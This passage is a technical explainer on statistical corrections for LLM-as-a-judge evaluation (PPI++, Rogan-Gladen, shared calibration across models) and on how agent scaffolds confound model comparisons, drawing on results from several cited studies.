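In Chen and colleagues' simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only about 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was also considerably biased.

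They then used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The three corrections compared as follows:

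| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

A Rogan-Gladen interval this wide covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1, so it gives almost no information about which model is better. Lee and colleagues got much narrower intervals from the same formula, at most 0.27 wide. Their six models had win rates from 21% to 85%, while all three of Chen and colleagues' pairs were close to 50%. Users' preferences between two similarly good replies are probably harder for a judge to predict. The estimated J was only 0.14 to 0.46 in Chen and colleagues' data, and each estimate came from fewer than 50 votes.

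With judges this weak, PPI++ gets most of its precision from the human labels. For a win rate near 50%, the variance formula implies that the best of these judges would make the interval about 10% narrower than the labels alone would, and the worst about 1%. A textbook interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would be 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the judges helped.

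### Choosing between the corrections

The two papers' results are compatible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Rogan-Gladen can have higher variance than other methods, and Chen and colleagues leave differences in the mix of labels to future work. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes the calibration-based approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

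If evaluators can label a random sample of the answers they want to score, PPI++ is usually the better choice. Random sampling makes the method's assumption true on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Evaluators can also sample some answers more heavily, such as those the judge failed, if they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the labels to compensate. Chen and colleagues outline a general formula for this kind of weighting.

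Rogan-Gladen is better suited to a calibration set whose share of correct answers differs from the evaluation set's, such as one that evaluators collected earlier or deliberately balanced. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. Using the same judge and instructions makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, since a judge may be more lenient with long answers or a particular model's style.

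If answer length is the problem, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results weighted by group size. Each error rate is then less certain because it is estimated from fewer labels. The method also helps only with differences the evaluator has thought of.

None of these methods corrects for errors in the human labels.

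### When people should grade the answers directly

If people can grade every test answer, the evaluator doesn't need a judge. With a larger test set, the evaluator has to decide whether to use the available labels to correct a judge or to report only the accuracy of the labelled answers.

Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. They assume a random calibration sample and an unlimited number of test answers for the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the corrected judge to ever be more precise. When both are 0.9, it is more precise only for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. When both are 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is not more precise at any accuracy.

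None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that also compares replies to the same instruction, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when it judged GPT-4's replies, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. Better judges may not solve the problem on Chatbot Arena, because users disagree about which reply is better, so no judge can predict every vote.

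PPI++ does better in this comparison. In large samples and with the best λ, it is at least as precise as the human labels alone, because setting λ to 0 removes the judge's grades from the estimate. The evaluator then only has to decide whether the gain in precision justifies the work of running the judge. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make 200 labels as informative as about 615, given 1,000 other test answers, compared with only 268 in the running example. With a judge as weak as the worst in Chen and colleagues' study, direct grading is simpler and about as precise.

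The precision gained from PPI++ also depends on the size of the test set, because the gain comes from the judge grading many answers that people have not labelled. If there are only as many unlabelled answers as labelled ones, even a perfect judge can at most halve the variance, because it only doubles the number of graded answers.

Direct grading of 200 answers from each of 20 models takes 4,000 labels, and PPI++ also needs a labelled random sample from each model. With Rogan-Gladen, the evaluator could estimate the judge's error rates once from 200 labelled answers and use them for all 20 models, but only if those rates are the same for every model.

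## When does correcting for the grader make the result worse?

If a judge is more lenient towards one model than another, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can increase the error the correction is meant to remove.

Suppose models A and B both answer 30% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from either model, but it rejects 70% of A's incorrect answers and only 60% of B's. The scores then depend on whose answers the evaluator labelled:

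| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Judge's raw score | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 0.30 | 0.417 | 0.117 |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

With shared error rates, the corrected gap is simply the raw gap divided by Youden's J:

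θ̂_B − θ̂_A = (p_B − p_A) / J.

An imperfect judge shrinks real differences between models by the factor J, so dividing by J restores them. But here the 7-point gap comes from the judge, and dividing by a J of 0.6 enlarges it to nearly 12 points. With a J of 0.2, the gap would grow to 35 points.

The confidence interval doesn't show that the correction has made the result worse. With 1,000 test answers per model and 200 labels, the corrected gap is 0.117 ± 0.076, so model B seems better.

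In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler derives the error for the general case. If a model's true accuracy is θ, borrowed error rates shift its corrected score by

[θ · Δq₁ − (1 − θ) · Δq₀] / J,

where Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model minus the borrowed values, and J comes from the borrowed values. For model B, this is 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.117. Switching to PPI++ does not help if the labels still come from another model. Fiedler shows that PPI++ then has to use a weight of 1/J to be unbiased, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

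He also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one series, J differed by 0.05 between the models while the judge's overall quality varied. When the same error rates were used to correct both models' scores, the 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and even less often at low J. In another series, J was 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on the other. At the largest difference in J, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from each model performed well in both series.

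The simulation was mild in one respect, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity rose together and the errors this caused partly cancelled. If a judge is more lenient towards one model, its sensitivity on that model is higher and its specificity is lower, so the errors add up.

### A wrong winner in biology

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of college-level questions. The true accuracies came from the answer key. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and graded whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration.

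The shared correction used labels only from Qwen, as if Qwen were the model already in use and Gemma 3 a newcomer that nobody had labelled yet. Biology had 717 questions, and Mistral Large's marks gave these results:

| Method | Labels | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | – | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | 0 | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
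| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 239 | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 478 | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | about 239 | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 478 | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but it trailed in the raw scores, and the shared correction more than doubled its deficit. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave a difference of −21.8 points, and the interval again excluded zero.

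Most of this error comes from a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers in the calibration set but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The formula predicts that borrowed error rates would make Gemma 3's score about 46 points too low, and it was actually 52 points too low. Part of the difference in sensitivity may come from the design of the test. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key checked only the final letter, so rejecting a correct answer for thin reasoning counted as a mistake by the judge.

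PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction but split them evenly between the two models, which was enough to find the right winner. It still overstated Gemma 3's lead by about 10 points. The results for both judges depend on a single random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set could explain part of that error.

In mathematics, Gemma 3 led the other model by only 0.3 points. After the shared correction, it trailed by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point.

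Two errors can also cancel and make a poor judge look accurate. In law, Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 a raw score of 72.3% and Qwen 69.8%, more than twice their true accuracies of 33.4% and 30.8%, but the raw difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6.

### Checking whether error rates carry over

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values (ΔJ), with confidence intervals. In biology, the problem was clear from these figures, as Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and the interval for ΔJ was far from zero.

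In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the ΔJ intervals included zero for both judges. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

ΔJ can also miss a large difference in leniency. If a judge's sensitivity is 10 points higher on one model and its specificity 10 points lower, J is the same for both models. With a J of 0.6, the shared correction would still be wrong by almost 17 points. Something similar seems to have happened in engineering, where Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's incorrect answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's. The ΔJ interval included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, although this would not have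 caught the failure with Gemma 4 31B judging mathematics, where neither difference was clear.

These checks require labelled answers from every model, which removes much of the reduction in labelling that shared calibration offers. They can also require many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.7 and 0.6 in the opening example, an evaluator needs about 350 incorrect answers from each model. At 30% accuracy, that means labelling about 500 random answers per model. The evaluator could use those labels to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 6 points without any judge.

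If the judge's error rates prove similar across a group of models, evaluators can reuse them in later tests of those models, but a newly released model still needs its own check.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without an answer key. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to notice, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from there.

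Correcting with an old calibration set can therefore inflate a new model's score. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, and the stronger model's true accuracy is 80%. Its raw score is 93%. Correcting with the specificity measured on the weaker model raises this to 96%, further from the true value. Correcting with the stronger model's own error rates would give the right answer on average, but J would be only 0.12, so with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels on randomly chosen answers, the margin of error would be about ±33 points.

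Judges also accept fewer correct solutions when the problems are harder, according to Zhou and colleagues, who found no clear trend in specificity. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets it wrong may reject a correct solution. Another language model was used to review the judges' reasoning, and it flagged such a mistake in 39.1% of wrong rejections on hard problems. More capable judges did not do much better on hard mathematics problems, where the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 0.65 (a J of about 0.3).

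A judge's error rates can therefore differ between models even if it treats their answers identically on every question. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers to easy questions and 70% of correct answers to hard ones. A weak model solves 40 of 50 easy questions and 5 of 50 hard ones, and a strong model solves 48 easy ones and 35 hard ones. The judge's overall sensitivity is 0.92 on the weak model and 0.84 on the strong one, because more of the strong model's correct answers are to hard questions.

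Calibrating easy and hard questions separately solves this problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that lets the judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs. Chen and colleagues leave errors that depend on difficulty to future work. Grouping by difficulty doesn't help when one model's mistakes are more convincing to the judge than another's on the same questions.

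### Judges that accept almost everything

Some judges are so lenient that J is close to zero on every model. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the models judge one another's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges usually accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

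The researchers call the judge's tendency to accept invalid feedback agreeableness bias. It barely lowers overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a judge that accepted everything would be right more than 92% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, J is 0.21. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch in error rates almost fivefold.

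Voting helps to some extent. The worst single judge misjudged one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 points. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired verdicts in the wrong format. The best rule on the repaired data was to reject feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. But voting can't correct a mistake that every judge misses, and all 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

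Jain and colleagues therefore estimated the quality of all the models and the error rates of all the judges together. If a share gᵢ of model i's feedback is valid, judge j should accept a share

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢ · q₁ⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − q₀ⱼ).

Fourteen judges each assess feedback from fourteen models, which gives 196 acceptance rates. From these, the method estimates 42 unknowns, which are a quality score for each model and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. A high acceptance rate may mean good feedback or a lenient judge, so the method needs human labels to tell these apart. Its largest error without labels was 15.8 points, but with labels for five models it predicted the sixth to within 1.2 points.

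The researchers call 1.2 points the maximum error, but it is an average over six predictions, because each of these trials had only one model left to predict. The test was also fairly easy, because the six models' shares of valid feedback ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%. Guessing that each model's share equaled the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average.

This regression still assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The assumption may have done little harm here because little of the feedback was invalid and errors by 14 judges can partly average out. A model that makes many more mistakes, or more convincing ones, would be a harder test. The method reduces the labelling needed for new models, but the first few need complete annotation. Labelling five of the six models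 took people an estimated 200 hours.

### Answers that suit the judge

A judge's error rates can also change because developers use it to choose between versions of their own system. If the judge overrates long or flattering answers, the version it scores highest may lead because its answers are longer or more flattering. That version's answers to the same questions then contain more of what the judge overrates, so error rates measured on an earlier version no longer apply.

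*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a direct check in which the evaluator labels a small random sample of the new version's answers and tests whether the calibrated judge scores are right on average. If they are, the evaluator can keep the old calibration. Otherwise, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of a system. The calibration from the basic version carried over to three others but failed on one that was deliberately unhelpful, whose true scores were 0.31 lower than the calibrated judge predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. The "true" scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows agreement with a stronger judge, not with people. A deliberately unhelpful system is also easy to catch, but a sample of 50 labels could easily miss a shift of 0.05. If the individual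 prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error for that sample is ±0.11.

Landesberg and Narayan also improved their rankings by including answer length in the calibration. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that simply removing the effect of length can make the result worse. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, length had a correlation of 0.79 with the human score, and correcting for it made the best summaries harder to find. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, the same correction reduced the share of the top two answers found from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because its reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also favors detail. The correction helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. Evaluators therefore need labels to find out whether length is a bias in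 their case, and a calibration fitted to those labels can learn this from them.

### A judge that is no better than the model

If each new model needs its own labels, the judge can save work only by making those labels go further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no better than the model it marks can at most double their value. The result holds under these conditions:

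- The evaluator labels a random sample of the model's answers, and both the labels and the judge's marks are simply right or wrong.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only these marks, without modelling individual questions.
- The judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

No correction of this kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. It multiplies the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Marking more answers with the judge does not raise this limit. When the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so the correction can at most double the effective number of labels.

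The judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 made 200 labels as informative as about 615 when the model answered half the questions correctly. When the model's accuracy is 95%, the same judge makes them only as informative as about 319. At that accuracy, the model gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and the judge also marks 5 in 100 wrongly, so the judge's marks are a much weaker guide to which answers are wrong.

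A weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X answers those 80 correctly and 5 more, and model Y answers the same 80 and 15 more. The judge gives X a score of 95, because X shares 15 of its mistakes, and gives Y only 85. Their true scores are 85 for X and 95 for Y. If an evaluator had calibrated this judge on weaker models, where J was positive, correcting the scores with that calibration would keep the wrong order and widen the gap.

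Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and estimated that even the best correction would usually help less than doubling the number of labels. The exceptions were cases where leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B. The models date from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

The limit doesn't always apply. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Grouping questions also falls outside the theorem's main condition, since the judge may be better than the model within some groups. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models, however, using a judge with grouped questions rarely reduced the labels needed by more than a factor of two, compared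 with choosing labels from the same groups without a judge.

Shared error rates can also appear to beat the limit, because they draw on labels from other models. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new model as for the old ones. Without that assumption, an evaluator whose judge is no better than the model should expect to collect at least half as many labels as direct grading would take.

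## Can the effect of the scaffold be separated from the model?

A scaffold's effect can be subtracted from a score only if it is the same for every model, much as a judge's error rates can be shared only between models that it treats alike. To find out whether it is the same, evaluators run several models with several scaffolds and split each score into five parts:

score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise,

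or, for model m with scaffold h,

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε.

The average μ covers all models and scaffolds in the test. The model effect α is how far a model's average across all scaffolds is above or below μ, and the scaffold effect β is the same difference for a scaffold across all models. The interaction γ is how much better or worse a model does with a particular scaffold than those two effects predict. Noise ε is the variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same scaffold. An evaluator who runs each combination only once cannot separate the interaction from the noise.

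Suppose an evaluator knows a model's score with scaffold B and wants to predict its score with scaffold A. The evaluator measures the difference between A and B on a reference model r and adds it to the new model's score. Apart from noise, the prediction is wrong by

(γ_rA − γ_rB) − (γ_mA − γ_mB).

The scaffold effect β does not appear in this error, so its size doesn't matter. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 30 points is easy to correct for, but one that helps some models and hurts others can ruin the correction even if it leaves the average unchanged.

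### A correction that misses by 14 points

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) ran many models using two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Agent is built for finding and editing code. The HAL Generalist Agent has general tools, such as web search, a Python interpreter and a file editor.

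Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, quote the leaderboard's results for three models as evidence of how much a scaffold can matter:

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist Agent | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |

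The original figures support this, with small differences. Zhang and colleagues give o4-mini's loss as "nearly 48" points, but it is exactly 48 at both low and high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too recent to appear in the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, so its scores come from the leaderboard's web page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*.

The average of these six scores is 36.7%. SWE-Agent's scaffold effect is +19.3 points, and o4-mini's model effect is −6.7 points. Adding both to the average gives a prediction of 49.3% for o4-mini with SWE-Agent. The actual score was 54%, and the 4.7-point difference combines noise with any interaction between the model and the scaffold.

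An evaluator who had tested only the first two models would conclude that the general scaffold lowers scores by 34 points. Correcting o4-mini's 6% by that amount gives 40%, which is 14 points too low.

A miss of that size could be chance with single runs on 50 tasks. The 95% margin of error on the miss is about ±20 points if the runs are treated as independent. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent on the leaderboard scored 54% and 68%, a difference of 14 points with nothing changed.

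The rest of the data is stronger evidence that the loss varies by model. Kapoor and colleagues tested 13 models with both scaffolds, counting each reasoning effort as a separate model. The models scored 26 points lower on average with the general scaffold, with individual results ranging from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 6. If the true loss were the same for all 13, noise would give the losses a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the actual standard deviation is 17. Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort lost only 8 points, from 54% to 46%, so the 34-point correction would raise its score to 80%.

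### Some scaffold effects are faults

Only DeepSeek R1 scored higher with the general scaffold (6%) than with SWE-Agent (zero). Its SWE-Agent run cost $4.16 for all 50 tasks, slightly less than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, although R1's price per token was more than ten times as high. R1 therefore probably did very little work before it stopped, and its zero looks more like a failed run than a poor match between model and scaffold. Without R1, the standard deviation of the losses is still 15 points.

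Kapoor and colleagues found several definite faults by having a language model search the records of their runs. One was in the official scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks, whose worked examples included tasks from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results. Comparing the examples with the test tasks would have exposed the leak before the first run.

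On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the benchmark's instructions required agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required them to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were giving up, and the grader counted this as an attempted answer. A scripted agent that always gives up in the way the scaffold requires would reveal this conflict, because the evaluator knows that the grader should record no attempt.

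Evaluators can use known-answer items like these to find faults in a scaffold's instructions and tools, but not to measure how well the scaffold suits a particular model, because no model takes part. To measure that, they have to repair the known faults and then run the models in the scaffold.

### Which matters more, the model or the scaffold?

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds of their own. The minimal one kept the whole history in view and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarized old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the averages of two runs:

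| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

Shi and colleagues, who built Harbor-Index, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and estimated the average effect of each model and scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

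The 7.8 and the 5.2 are not on the same scale, since one compares variances and the other ranges. Measured by range, the scaffolds in the study by Zhang and colleagues mattered about 2.9 times as much as the models. The contradiction remains, but the choice of models and scaffolds can explain most of it.

Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they had almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and they designed one scaffold to be basic and another to be thorough. Both choices raise the ratio. Shi and colleagues lowered the ratio by comparing models that ranged from GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, to the leading models of the time, and by using four scaffolds that were finished products their developers had tried to make work well. An average over 54 benchmarks can also hide large effects that go in opposite directions on different benchmarks.

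Their scaffold figure has another weakness. Each model ran with Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with any company's models, and with one made by its own developer, such as Codex for GPT or Claude Code for Claude. No GPT model ran with Claude Code. If Codex beats Terminus-2 on GPT models, we can't tell from these data whether Codex is a better scaffold in general or only suits GPT models.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by running each of ten models with each of seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Its reference solutions got full credit on every task, so impossible tasks are unlikely to have caused the differences in scores.

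Applying the decomposition to the published scores gives these shares of the total variation (rounded):

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified Mini: 13 models, 2 scaffolds | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Yao and colleagues: 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
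| The same without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The last three rows use the same tasks and scaffolds. In one row the model appears to matter more than six times as much as the scaffold, and in another about as much, only because two weak models are included in one and excluded from the other. There is therefore no general answer to which matters more, because the ratio depends on which models and scaffolds were tested.

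Zhang and colleagues also write that the scaffold gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini are much larger than the spread between models with either scaffold. This is true of the three models they quote, but across all 13, scores span 54 points with SWE-Agent and 46 with the general scaffold, and the largest scaffold gap is 48 points.

The last column matters most for correcting a score. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the interaction is small compared with the scaffold effect, so subtracting the scaffold effect would work tolerably well. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each, and a correction based on those two models would be off by 4.5 points for GLM-5.1. But the three models' average scores are less than 2 points apart, so an error of this size is enough to change their order, and a different model ranks first under each of the three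 scaffolds. Repeated runs of the same model and scaffold never differed by more than a point, so noise between runs does not explain the changes in order, though a different 100 tasks might well produce another order.

### Are strong models less sensitive?

Yao and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of scaffold matters less for more capable models, so the problem may shrink as models improve. They measured each model's sensitivity as the standard deviation of its average scores with seven scaffolds. The correlation between a model's overall average and its sensitivity was −0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models, had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest, scored 65.1 with the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 with Goose.

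Without Qwen, the correlation is −0.67, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with nine models. The correlation also depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score hardly changed with the scaffold, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. A scaffold can determine whether a model finishes a task or only nearly finishes it, and most agent benchmarks give credit only for finishing.

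Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than switching between leading models. Zhang and colleagues cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. With a standardized scaffold called SEAL, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 55.4%.

Only the 45.9% score can be compared with the other five, because those models also ran with SEAL. The 9.5-point gap cannot be used to correct the other five scores, because two scores from one model do not show whether Claude Code would help every model or suits Anthropic's own models in particular.

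### How often two scaffolds agree on a ranking

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. They used data from all nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how closely two scaffolds agree on the same tasks. A value of 1 means that the choice of scaffold makes no difference to how the models compare, and 0 means that the two sets of results are unrelated.

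Let σ²_M be the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, σ²_IM the variance from models doing better on particular tasks, and σ²_MA the interaction between models and scaffolds. With n tasks, the agreement is

(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n),

where σ²_e is everything left over, including noise. The scaffold effect does not appear, because raising every model's score equally leaves the order unchanged.

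Agreement ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the intervals do not overlap, so agreement probably differs between at least these two benchmarks.

The choice of models again explains part of the difference. With CORE-Bench's own scaffold, the models Kapoor and colleagues tested scored between 6.7% and 51.1%. With SeeAct, one of the two scaffolds for Online Mind2Web, they scored between 26.7% and 42.3%. When models' scores are far apart, a moderate interaction between scaffold and model rarely changes their order.

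A scaffold can still change individual models' scores substantially on a benchmark with high agreement. On CORE-Bench, which has high agreement, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 lost almost 10.

### Linking scaffolds through anchor items

School testing uses anchor items to link different versions of an exam. It would be convenient if evaluators could link scaffolds the same way, by running a few shared tasks to work out how to convert scores from one scaffold to another.

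The usual tool for this is the Rasch model, a simpler form of the curve that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. Only the ability θ and the difficulty b remain, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − b).

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

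If two versions of an exam differ in difficulty, the model expresses the difference as a number of units and adjusts every pupil's result for it.

A third term can represent the scaffold:

P = σ(θ_m − b_i + s_h),

where s_h is how much scaffold h helps. Examiners use the same extension, called the many-facet Rasch model, to allow for markers who are stricter than others.

Measuring the scaffold's effect in log-odds has an advantage over subtracting percentage points, because the corrected score always stays between 0% and 100%. A scaffold that lowers performance by one unit takes a score of 73% down to 50%, but a score of 12% only down to 5%. If all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini were equally difficult, the 34-point losses of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would be 1.4 and 1.8 units, and o4-mini's loss would be 2.9. The interaction between scaffold and model therefore remains on this scale.

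Shared tasks alone cannot separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. If one model runs with scaffold A and another runs the same tasks with scaffold B, a weaker model and a worse scaffold have the same effect on the results, because each lowers the probability of success on every task in the same way. The evaluator also needs either anchor models, which run with both scaffolds so that the evaluator can measure how much the scaffold changes their results, or anchor tasks, whose difficulty does not depend on the scaffold. Such tasks are hard to find. Even on multiple-choice questions without tools, Verma changed one model's accuracy by 34 points just by reordering the examples in the prompt.

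### When the scaffold changes which tasks are hard

The link also assumes that a scaffold makes every task easier or harder by the same amount. In school testing, an item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for equally able people in another. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, so a test designer would not use it as an anchor.

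Scaffolds can easily have this effect. Suppose scaffold A has a good file editor but poor web search, and scaffold B has the reverse. A model runs with B, and the evaluator wants to know how it would have done with A. All the anchor tasks happen to involve editing files:

| Tasks | Result with A | Result with B | Prediction for A, from B and the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 62% | 38% | 62% |
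| Web research | 38% | 62% | 82% |
| Equal mix of both | 50% | 50% | 72% |

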